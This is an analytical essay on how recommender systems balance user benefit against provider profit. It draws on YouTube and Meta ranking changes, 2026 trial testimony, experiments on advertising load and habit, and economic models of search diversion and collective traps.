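Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find two explanations for YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time, in both research and YouTube's public statements. The first is that watch time is a better sign that people found a video worthwhile, because misleading titles and thumbnails attract clicks from people who soon stop watching. The second is that longer sessions give YouTube more chances to show advertisements, and it made the switch while trying to make its advertising business viable. Gamba and colleagues point out that both explanations can be true.

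A hypothetical example shows where the two explanations agree and where they don't.

| Video | Clicks per 100 showings | Average minutes watched | Minutes watched per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Two-minute repair guide | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| The same guide padded to ten minutes | 5 | 6 | 30 |

Ranking by watch time instead of clicks moves the misleading video from first place to last, which is better for viewers and for advertising income. But it also puts the padded guide above the short one. This earns YouTube more but wastes the time of someone with a leaking tap.

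We therefore can't tell from the switch alone which motive mattered more. YouTube's choices when watch time conflicts with what viewers value would be more informative, but there is little evidence about them. YouTube offers timers and reminders to take a break, which presumably reduce viewing somewhat. However, Gamba and colleagues cite reports that when YouTube introduced safeguards under regulatory pressure, it designed them in ways that limited their effect on watch time. They also describe it as unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction better than clicks do.

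The motive matters less for the selection argument. People at YouTube who wanted better recommendations supported watch time, and so did people who wanted more advertising income. Only the first group would have supported a signal that served viewers equally well but reduced income.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook made what it called "meaningful social interactions" an objective of its ranking. It gave extra weight to behaviours such as comments and reactions, and counted an emoji reaction as five likes.

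There was a plausible reason for this. Participants in the workshop said that behaviours that take more effort, such as choosing a reaction instead of a like, tend to matter more for retention. X's weights in August 2026 are consistent with this, at 20 for copying a link and 0.5 for a like. But the extra effort of choosing an emoji shows that a post provoked a stronger response, not that the user was glad to see it, and "angry" counted as much as "love".

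Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a neighbour's holiday photo and a 1% chance of giving it an emoji reaction. A post about a political scandal has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reaction, mostly "angry". If likes and reactions have equal weight, the photo scores 0.11 and the scandal post 0.07. If a reaction counts five times as much as a like, the scandal post scores 0.19 and the photo 0.15. The two posts tie when a reaction counts three times as much.

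Facebook compared the new ranking with a holdout group. In 2018, it found that the ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. According to a 2019 document, the effects on satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who mattered to the user were barely significant or not significant, even with large samples.

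These results provide little evidence that the change made Facebook much more meaningful for users or made them miserable. They also leave out its effects on suppliers, which experiments on individual users don't measure. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher when it expected people to comment on or share them. The company had evidently decided that comments and shares were unsuitable signals for at least one kind of post.

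Facebook and YouTube both presented their changes as improvements for users. Each company replaced or supplemented one quick signal with others that its engineers could still measure in tests lasting a week or two.

### Time-spent goals in the 2026 trials

Lawsuits over young people's use of social media have made some of these companies' internal goals public. In the best-known case, brought by a 20-year-old woman, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026. Both companies are appealing, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

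Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, reported that in 2013 YouTube set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, told a California jury that YouTube was "not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value. According to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*, he added that YouTube wanted people to find what they wanted quickly and would regard endless scrolling as a failure.

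Goodrow may well have described his engineers' intentions correctly. But if managers judged the engineers' work by progress towards a billion hours, changes that added hours had an advantage whatever they intended. The exhibits would be more useful if they showed how often YouTube rejected a change that added hours because viewers valued the results less.

Meta also had goals for time spent. In a 2015 email, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted users to spend 12% more time on the service in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Some goals concerned young users. A 2016 email described "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal, as The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reported from a separate trial in Oakland. Another email, in a list of exhibits published by the campaign group Tech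 Oversight (2026), stated that Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. When shown documents about increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

Zuckerberg estimated that teenagers account for less than 1% of Instagram's revenue, and offered this as a reason why Meta would not target them. Critics answer that Meta wants them because they may stay for decades. The title of an internal study shown in Oakland, "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones", suggests that at least some employees saw young users this way.

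Zuckerberg said in a deposition for a New Mexico case that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" at Meta, but that the company had focused on other measures since some point in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). In Los Angeles he said that Meta now aims for "utility and value". Jacobs reports in *Big Tech is finally on trial for how it built its algorithms* that Meta argued in court filings that the plaintiffs had "cherry-picked" its emails and that it had put teenagers' safety ahead of growth for over a decade.

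Some later documents seem to conflict with this account. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle's *Takeaways* describes a 2022 list of "milestones" in which Instagram expected average daily use to rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg said that Meta expected to see these results if it did good work, and that they were not goals. In another document, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that its short-video feature, Reels, had driven time spent to record levels and that his "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram compared with its competitors.

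A milestone may be only a forecast. To tell whether it was a target, an outsider would need to know whether Meta rewarded teams for reaching it or rejected changes that put it at risk, and the reported testimony does not settle this. Mosseri's remark is stronger evidence because he used the word "goal" himself, and Instagram introduced Reels years after Meta had, according to Zuckerberg, moved on. But it was one executive's personal goal, not a target for the whole company.

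Zuckerberg also defended increased use as a sign of success, saying he believed in the "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable to them (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online*). That is often true, but a rise from 40 to 46 minutes could also mean that people find it harder to stop, as in the two-selves model.

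Some of Meta's employees worried about this, and one of the people involved in Amazon's project had the same worry about its profit score. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a Meta employee who feared that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". In that order, issued in June 2026, a federal judge refused to decide the Oakland case in Meta's favour without a trial. At that stage, a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, here the states, so the order is not a finding that the employee was right. Meta disputes that its services are addictive and argues that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis.

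The order also quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation that treats compulsive use as a business problem. In a survey of teenagers on Instagram, 56% said they found it difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. A two-week test that counts sessions would include the extra visits by a teenager who can't stop scrolling, but would probably end before she deleted Instagram.

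## When serving users is also profitable

A teenager who deletes Instagram because she can't control her use of it costs Meta years of future advertising income. Providers' strongest defence rests on cases like hers, and it has two premises:

1. People leave a service, or use it less, when it doesn't serve them well.
2. Their departures eventually cost the provider more than it gained by serving them badly.

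If both are true, a provider that looks far enough ahead will serve its users, even if it cares only about money. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012 would then be ordinary good business, and bad recommendations would be mostly the fault of short tests and impatient managers.

How much a departure costs can be worked out roughly. Suppose a user brings in *m* a month, a share *d* of users leaves each month, and the company discounts future income at a monthly rate *r*. A user is then worth about

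$$V = \frac{m}{d+r}$$

Suppose 2% of users leave each month, and the company could earn 5% more per user by sending everyone more notifications. A very impatient company, with *r* at 10%, gains from the change as long as monthly departures stay below 2.6%. The limit falls to 2.15% when *r* is 1%, and to 2.10% for a company with unlimited patience. A patient company would therefore reject many changes that annoy people, but not all. If the notifications irritate everybody but drive out only one extra user in 2,000 each month, they are profitable however patient the company is.

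So the defence depends on how strongly people react when a service gets worse, and on whether the people who stay are benefiting.

### Losses that later become gains

Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer of the terms that mark down low-quality posts. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and they saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the early result from a leaked 2019 document and the later one from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't report how much activity fell.

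YouTube had a similar result more quickly when it demoted tabloid-style videos, and the lost watch time came back within three months. Sigerson and colleagues list several more examples. When Facebook stopped sending people its less relevant notifications, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months.

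In a more recent example, Pinterest's engineers measured the value of new posts by removing them from one group's recommendations and removing the same number of random posts from another's. Showing new posts lowers engagement at first, because the system has little evidence about who will like them. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports that better retention later outweighed this loss. Pinterest apparently gained from exploring people's tastes, while Besbes and colleagues' model predicted that a patient provider would lose very little by doing so.

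In all these cases except YouTube's home page, a company that looked only at the first few weeks would have chosen the version that was eventually less popular. These cases are good evidence that users' interests and the provider's can coincide over a longer period.

It is less clear how often an effect changes direction between the short run and the long run. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues held thought such reversals were rare, and suspected that published examples exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Researchers at Microsoft wrote in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant gain had turned into a significant loss, or the reverse. The workshop participants named three exceptions: changes to content quality or relevance, games that charge players too aggressively, and some price tests. Reversals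 could therefore matter a good deal for ranking even if they are rare among all of a company's experiments, most of which may have nothing to do with quality.

If reversals are rare, providers can say that their short tests usually detect what keeps people coming back. But then looking further ahead would change few of their decisions, and they can't blame impatience for most of the harm critics complain of.

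A change can also pass a long test without helping users. Pinterest tested badges, the marks on an app's icon that tell people something new is waiting, for over a year. They raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. Any company that judged the badges by retention would keep them. But the number of daily users would rise whether the badges reminded people of something they enjoy or pushed them to open an app they would have been content to ignore.

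The presence of quality terms in a ranking formula does not alone support the defence either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies also add them to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores and journalists, or for ethical reasons. The holdout results are better evidence because they show what happened to users' activity.

### What happens without engagement ranking

The defence depends on people reacting strongly to what a feed shows them, and experiments with chronological feeds show that they do.

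In 2020 experiments by Guess and colleagues, which found no effect on political hostility, Facebook and Instagram gave random groups of users mostly chronological feeds. Over the next three months, time spent fell by an average of about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological timeline since 2016, and Bandy and Lazovich reported in 2022 that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several companies have run such experiments for months or years and found lasting falls in time spent and retention.

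These effects are many times larger than those of the quality terms, and they leave little doubt that ranking holds people's attention. But they don't show that ranking makes people better off, because a feed that became more tempting but no more valuable would also increase time spent, as the two-selves model shows. When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual posts, users preferred the platform's choices to the newest posts by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from seeing so many more posts.

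The comparison also tests more than predicted engagement, because the ordinary feeds on these services include quality terms that the chronological feeds partly or wholly lacked. The chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. In Twitter's chronological group, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. Some people may have spent less time on the chronological feeds because they saw more low-quality posts, rather than because they missed posts chosen for engagement.

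Even if users prefer the ranked feed to a chronological one, a third feed might suit them better than either, such as one ranked by what people say they want to see. If users spent 10% less time on that feed than on the current one, anyone who measured success by time spent would consider it a failure, even if users preferred it.

The experiments also don't show how suppliers would respond to a chronological feed, because suppliers kept writing for the ranked feed that everyone else saw. If a whole service became chronological, users might like it even less because accounts that post every ten minutes would gain an advantage, or they might like it more because suppliers might stop writing posts designed to provoke comments.

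### How much advertising users will tolerate

Advertising is a more direct test of the defence, because the same advertisement that earns the provider money also interrupts the user. A provider can easily measure what it gains from showing another advertisement, but it takes much longer to find out what it loses.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether the ads on its search engine changed users' habits. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, the difference in their clicks doesn't show whether anyone's habits have changed. Google therefore showed both groups the same ads afterwards, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned during the test. People who had seen poor ads became less willing to click on later ones, which Google calls "ads blindness",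 and people who had seen good ads became more willing. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the research paper behind this account, reports that the change depended on how relevant the earlier ads were and on the quality of the pages they led to.

In 2011, Google acted on these findings by changing how it ranks search ads to account for their long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of search ads on phones by about half over two years and reported that both users and the business gained. The researchers called the belief that "more ads equals more money" misguided in the long term. They worked for Google and gave no figures for the gains, but Google's decision to halve ads on a growing part of its business suggests that it believed the gains were real.

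The defence works well for Google because advertisers pay it for clicks, which users can easily withhold. A user who has learned to ignore advertisements costs Google money even if they keep using its services.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that Pandora ran on almost 35 million users from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora assigned listeners to nine groups, varying how often it interrupted the music and how many advertisements it played each time. The group with the fewest advertisements heard an average of 2.7 an hour, and the group with the most heard 5.0.

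Each additional advertisement per hour reduced listening time on Pandora by 2.1%. About a fifth of this came from shorter listening on the days people used Pandora, and the rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all. The effects kept growing for over a year, and the final estimate was about three times what a one-month test would have shown.

Those results seem to support the provider's case for patience, but the effect was small even after 21 months. Let ε be the elasticity of listening, the percentage change in hours when the number of advertisements per hour rises by 1%. If *a* is the number per hour, the total number that Pandora plays changes by about

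$$(1+\varepsilon)\,\frac{\Delta a}{a}$$

The short-run estimate of ε was −0.02 and the long-run estimate was −0.07. If Pandora raised its advertising by 10%, a manager with one month of data would expect to play 9.8% more advertisements in total, and a manager with 21 months of data would expect to play 9.3% more. Both would want to go ahead if Pandora could sell the extra slots at the same price. The researchers don't discuss what Pandora should do, because Pandora let them publish only if they kept to the scientific results.

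More advertising led more people to buy the ad-free version, at $4.99 a month, so Pandora kept some of the listeners who disliked the interruptions. In *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) describe a later experiment that varied the advertising for more than seven million listeners over 18 months. They calculated that Pandora could raise its subscription profits by 7%, without reducing its advertising profits, by playing more advertisements to some listeners and fewer to others. Listeners as a whole would be about 2% worse off. Although 18 months is long for a test in this industry, the resulting policy would still benefit Pandora at its listeners' expense.

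Facebook users are about as tolerant of advertisements as Pandora's listeners. Since 2013, Facebook has assigned 0.5% of its users to a feed without advertisements for as long as they have an account. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) found that people with advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited their own sample of 1,810 American users to install a browser extension, which hid most of the advertisements for some of them.

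| Experiment | Change in advertising | Effect on use | Size of elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora, 2014–2016 | Between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour | 2.1% fewer hours for each one added | 0.07 |
| Facebook, users assigned since 2013 | Ordinary feed compared with none | 9.4% less time with advertisements | 0.09 |
| Facebook with browser extension | 82% fewer | 6% more time | Below 0.1 |

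At an elasticity of 1, extra advertising would drive away enough use to cancel the provider's gain. All three estimates are below 0.1. The browser extension worked only on computers, so participants who also used Facebook on their phones still saw advertisements there, which may have weakened their reaction. But the effect did not grow when the experiment continued to 19 weeks. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, based on field experiments on Facebook and Instagram, also found low sensitivity to advertising. That research began as work that Meta commissioned for its antitrust case, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Time based competition defines digital markets*.

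Users may tolerate advertisements because they don't mind them much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this in March and April 2022 by asking 53,083 people in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum chosen at random between $5 and $100. A few of those who accepted would actually receive the money, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook without advertisements and $31.04 to give it up with them. The gap of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance.

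This is one of the best results providers can point to. It suggests that advertising, the most obvious way Facebook puts its own income ahead of its users' wishes, makes Facebook only slightly less valuable to them. However, the researchers could not rule out that the feed without advertisements was worth up to $3.06 more, about 10% of its value and close to the difference in time spent. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who ran their experiment without Meta, also found that hiding advertisements did not change how much money people wanted for leaving Facebook.

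They also found that the interests of users and Facebook coincide in the choice of advertisements. For some users, the extension replaced each advertisement with one meant for somebody else. These users clicked on far fewer advertisements and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on Facebook, so well-chosen advertisements apparently help keep people there. In the researchers' simulations, a Facebook funded by advertising earned about as much as one funded by subscriptions and left users better off, because people react much more strongly to monetary prices than to advertisements.

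However, neither experiment tested critics' main complaint about advertising, which is that a company paid for attention will choose posts that hold attention, including angry or misleading ones. People in Facebook's group without advertisements still received posts from a company that made its money from advertising, so hiding the advertisements didn't change the company's reason for choosing those posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their conclusion holds for a given quality of content.

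In their model, a profit-maximising company would also show the most advertisements to the people who react least to them, and fewer to those likely to leave. Facebook's advertising levels do differ persistently from user to user, and differences between people account for two-thirds of the daily variation. If Facebook sets these levels as the model predicts, its concern about losing users protects each user only to the extent that she is willing to leave.

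### Does staying show that people benefit?

Users' reluctance to leave Facebook could mean that they get a lot of value from it. In a series of auctions reported in Tufts Now's *Cost to Walk Away from Facebook for a Year?* (2018), people wanted an average of more than $1,000 to close their accounts for a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list median US values of $48 to $100 for a month of Facebook, taken from several studies. By these figures, Facebook is worth far more to its users than it earns from them.

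But the sum someone demands for giving up a habit includes compensation for missing it. It also depends on whether their friends will still be using the service.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who did spent more time with friends and family and watched more television. They knew less about the news and reported being slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards they used Facebook less than the control group and valued it less. This suggests that their first valuation reflected more than Facebook's benefit to them. Some had presumably overestimated how much they would miss it, or had got out of the habit.

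More recent work has found smaller effects on mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) analysed two large experiments run before the 2020 American election. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who stayed off for only one. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations.

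Facebook can still be valuable to the people who use it, since mood is only part of what they care about, and those who left in 2018 followed the news less closely. The figures also help in interpreting the experiments with chronological feeds. If giving up Facebook improves mood by only 0.06 standard deviations, using it a fifth less might improve it by about 0.01, which those experiments were too small to detect. Their lack of a clear effect on well-being therefore supports neither the providers nor their critics.

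The most direct evidence against treating use as a measure of benefit comes from people who try to use their phones less. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The researchers paid some participants to cut down on social media for a few weeks. These participants still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that current use partly depends on past use. The researchers gave others an app to limit their own screen time. Although nobody paid them to use it, it reduced their use of the studied apps by about 16% over 12 weeks.

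A person who is satisfied with how much she uses an app has no need to limit her use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used these results and a mathematical model of habit to estimate that lack of self-control accounts for 31% of social media use. By that estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on social media would spend about 41 minutes if she could stick to her plans. The figure depends on the model, and people who join an experiment on screen time may worry about their own more than most people do.

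The same estimate implies that people want more than two-thirds of the time they spend. Staying on a service is therefore fair evidence that they get something from it, but the last 19 minutes of that hour are poor evidence that more use would be better. A provider that earns by the minute makes money from those minutes too. Because such a user doesn't leave, a holdout that tracked retention for years might never reveal the problem.

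Aridor (2021), in *Demand for Digital Attention*, found a similar sign of habit. He blocked Instagram or YouTube on people's phones and tracked what they did instead. Those who lost Instagram used it less after he restored it than they had before. They may have broken a habit or discovered alternatives they liked better. Either way, their earlier use was a poor measure of how much they wanted to use Instagram after going without it.

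Companies tend to interpret the same behaviour more favourably. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people typically returned to a service about 2.7 hours sooner after visits of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth also predicted retention better than scrolling past a large number. A company that acted on these findings would reward more considered behaviour than scrolling, which benefits users. But people with a strong habit also make long visits and return quickly, and the paper acknowledges that this correlation does not prove causation.

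In an experiment, a large short-video service tried to get people to go to bed, but they used the service more. Between one and five in the morning, it raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared users who received this treatment with a randomly chosen control group. During the week of the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

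Luo and colleagues explain this by noting that the recommender system had rarely shown celebrity videos to some of these users, so it had little evidence that they liked them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system went on recommending similar videos. The researchers see this as correcting a mistake about people's tastes, and by the standard of revealed preference they are right. Some viewers may well have been glad to discover videos they enjoyed.

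The company had set out to reduce late-night viewing because it considered the habit unhealthy. If its engineers had tested the same videos as an ordinary ranking change, without knowing their purpose, the rise in use would have been a reason to release the videos to everyone.

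## Why users and competitors may not correct the provider

If patience alone doesn't make a provider serve its users, the pressure has to come from outside. Users could leave, or a competitor could offer them something better. People who think that provider preferences dominate recommender systems doubt that either will happen, for five reasons:

1. The provider alone decides what the system pursues.
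2. The recommendations that pay the provider best are often not the best ones for the user.
3. Users can't tell when the two differ.
4. Leaving costs users too much.
5. Competitors have the same incentives, so users would find nothing better elsewhere.

### Control over the objective

Users constantly influence a recommender system, but mostly through the data they generate. X, for example, did not ask its users whether a reply should count ten times as much as a like. Suppliers are also at a disadvantage. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) point out that a provider may know a great deal about the preferences of all its users, while each supplier deals with only a small fraction of those users.

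But a provider can choose its system's objective and still not get the results it wants. Boutilier and colleagues, who work at Google, observe that most practical recommender systems try to find the best item for one user at a time and ignore the effects on everyone else. Suppose that a video service always sends beginners to the most popular cookery channel. A smaller channel may close for lack of viewers, even though some users would have preferred it later. Some bad recommendations therefore hurt both users and the provider, and the provider has its own reasons to correct them.

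### When steering pays

In *Why do intermediaries divert search?*, Hagiu and Jullien (2011) study an intermediary that helps shoppers find stores. It can take a shopper straight to the store that suits her, or make her look at others first. They call the second option diverting search and identify two motives for it. Diversion can bring in more money per visit, though it reduces the number of visits, and it can influence the stores' decisions, such as their prices.

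A simplified example shows how the trade-off between visits and income works. Suppose a shopping site diverts a share *s* of its searches. Diverting all of them would raise income per visit by a proportion *g* and reduce the number of visits by a proportion *k*. Relative to a site that never diverts, its income and its most profitable share of diverted searches are

$$R(s) = (1+gs)(1-ks) \qquad\qquad s^* = \frac{g-k}{2gk}$$

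provided that *s*\* lies between 0 and 1. If *g* is 50% and *k* is 30%, the site does best by diverting two-thirds of searches. It loses a fifth of its visits and still earns about 7% more.

Suppose the site also charges an entry fee worth 40% of what it earns from an undiverted visit. It then loses the fee with each lost visit too, so the best share falls to 27%. Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, likewise find that platforms that charge consumers for access have weaker incentives to divert them. So, other things being equal, a subscription service should steer its users less than a free one, but it may still steer them.

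Steering doesn't always leave users worse off, however. De Corniere and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, worked out when it does. Two sellers compete for customers with different tastes, and an intermediary that belongs to one of them tells customers which to choose. It sends some customers to its own seller although the rival would suit them slightly better. The effect depends on how the sellers compete:

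- Under *conflict*, a seller that offers customers more earns less from each of them. Price competition is the usual case.
- Under *congruence*, a seller that offers customers more also earns more from each of them. An example is a free website that can charge more for advertisements beside better articles.

In both cases, a seller with a guaranteed flow of customers has more reason to raise its income per customer. It does this by charging more under conflict and by improving its product under congruence. The rival loses customers and does the opposite, lowering its price under conflict and its quality under congruence.

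The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. All customers rely on the intermediary, and a complete mismatch of taste costs a customer $3. The intermediary sends its own seller the customers who prefer that seller, plus another tenth of all customers. For the websites, each extra dollar of value to a visitor brings in an extra dollar of advertising revenue.

| Compared with unbiased advice | Two shops competing on price | Two free sites, quality cheap to improve | Two free sites, quality 75% more costly to improve |
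|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured seller's offer | $0.20 worse | $0.60 better | $0.15 better |
| Rival's offer | $0.20 better | $0.60 worse | $0.15 worse |
| Customers sent to favoured seller | 53% | 80% | 65% |
| Average effect on customers | −$0.02 | +$0.09 | −$0.02 |

Bias helps consumers only in the middle column, where the favoured site improves enough to outweigh the mismatches. De Corniere and Taylor find that bias always harms consumers under conflict, but can help them under congruence if improving quality is cheap enough and the sellers compete closely. They also find that forcing the intermediary to recommend both sellers equally often is ineffective in either case.

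This is the best reply to anyone who treats self-preferencing as harmful by definition, but it doesn't show that bias is harmless on every free service. The favourable result requires income per user to rise with the value users get from the product. On a video service that sells advertising by the minute, income can also rise when suppliers pad their videos, which makes viewers worse off.

### What users can see

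Users often have little evidence that a recommendation favors the provider's profit. A customer used to best-seller lists would have no reason to complain about Zhang and colleagues' profit-ordered film menu, and the chatbots that Wu and colleagues tested often did not mention that a flight was sponsored.

People do learn from repeated disappointment, as Google found with poor advertisements and Bing with poor search results. They learn best when they can judge the result themselves. A user soon knows whether a search has answered her question, but a traveller who never sees the cheaper flight doesn't find out that she paid more than she had to.

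Even complete knowledge of the provider's policy might not protect a user. In *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025), a monopolist announces how often it will recommend a product to consumers the product doesn't suit, and consumers follow the recommendations anyway.

Suppose a shop sells a gadget that costs it $75. Of every 100 customers, 50 are flexible and value the gadget at $90. The other 50 are picky. The gadget would suit 25 of them, who would value it at $110, while the other 25 would value it at $30. The shop knows which picky customers the gadget would suit, but they don't. It has to charge everyone the same price.

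| Policy | Sales | Profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend only good matches, price $110 | 25 | $875 | $0 |
| Recommend only good matches, price $90 | 75 | $1,125 | $500 |
| Also recommend to a third of the bad matches, price $90 | about 83 | $1,250 | $0 |

Under the last policy, a gadget recommended to a picky customer has a 75% chance of suiting her. It is worth $90 to her on average, so she is willing to pay $90 even though she knows that one recommendation in four is bad. The eight or so customers who get a gadget they don't like lose $60 each, which cancels the gains of those who like theirs.

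A law that made the shop publish its policy would change nothing here, because customers already know it. Banning the bad recommendations would help in this example, but Peitz and Sobolev show that such bans can backfire. If 62 of the 100 customers were picky, a shop under a ban would earn the most by charging $110 and losing the 38 flexible ones. The ban would stop the bad purchases, but the lost sales would destroy more value than those purchases had.

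The result depends on the shop having no competitor. A picky customer choosing between two shops with the same prices would go to the one with more honest recommendations.

### Captive users and attention rents

How far a provider can divert users depends on how many it would lose. In the shopping site example, where diversion adds up to 50% to income per visit, the most profitable policy changes quickly as users become more reluctant to leave.

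| Visits lost if the site diverted every search | Most profitable share of searches to divert |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 25% | 100% |

Tim O'Reilly, Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato developed a theory of this kind of change in *Algorithmic Attention Rents* (2023). In economics, a *rent* is income above what a company needs to stay in the business. Users have limited attention, and the ranking largely determines where it goes. A young platform has to attract people, so it gives the best positions to the most useful results. Once users and suppliers depend on it, the platform can give those positions to whatever earns it more, such as advertisements. Users then get worse results, and suppliers have to pay for attention they used to get free.

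The theory fits the Federal Trade Commission's allegations about Amazon's search advertisements, though no court has yet upheld them. It also fits the finding that Facebook and Pandora users react very little to extra advertising. If they reacted as little to worse recommendations, a provider could divert a great deal of attention before its losses equaled its gains.

But results that get worse over the years don't prove that a platform is collecting rents, because it may have been losing money on its generous early results and now be covering its costs. Google's cut in phone advertisements also shows that dominant platforms don't always make their service worse when they could. To show that a platform was collecting a rent, a researcher would need to estimate how good its results would have been if users could easily leave.

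### An experiment on collective traps

People may also stay on a platform because everyone else has stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. Earlier researchers asked how much money people would want in exchange for giving up a platform while everyone else kept using it. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked how much people would want if their fellow students gave it up too.

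The TikTok survey ran in July 2023 and the Instagram survey in August and September. After a practice round, each student chose repeatedly between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for varying sums of money. These choices measured how much the student valued the account, to within $20. A computer set the real offer at random, so nobody could raise it by exaggerating.

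The students first valued their account assuming that nobody else at their university would deactivate. Next, they imagined that the researchers had asked all the other participating students to deactivate for payment. Finally, they chose between leaving things as they were and deactivating the accounts of all participating students, including their own. In this step, they could demand money or offer to pay. The researchers said they would carry out one of the two large-scale options at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students.

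| Average value to users of four weeks' access | TikTok (371 users) | Instagram (235 users) |
|---|---|---|
| If only this student leaves | $55 | $47 |
| If the other students have also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| If everyone leaves together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit the app on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. The evidence for Instagram is weaker, since the average offer for everyone to quit was close to zero and fewer than half of its users would have paid. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, reports that the average offer to shut down TikTok on campus rose to $43 when they included students who didn't use it.

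Bursztyn and colleagues explain the change of sign by separating two comparisons. Write *u*(1, *X*) for what a person gets from using a platform when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) for what she gets from staying off it. If nobody uses the platform, she gets zero. Then

$$\underbrace{u(1,X)-u(0,X)}_{\text{value of using it, given that others do}} = \underbrace{u(1,X)}_{\text{value of its existence}} - \underbrace{u(0,X)}_{\text{value of being left out}}$$

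Using TikTok makes the average student $55 better off than she would be as the only one without it, but $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it. Being the only one without it must therefore leave her $79 worse off than if nobody had it. When the researchers asked students why they kept using a platform they would rather not have around, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

This undermines the argument that people must benefit from a product because they choose it or would demand money to give it up. The $31 a month that the median Facebook user wanted in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study is also the payment needed to quit while other people stayed. It shows that Facebook is worth using once other people are on it, but not that its users are glad it exists. Unlike the two-selves model, this objection doesn't assume that anyone is impulsive or mistaken.

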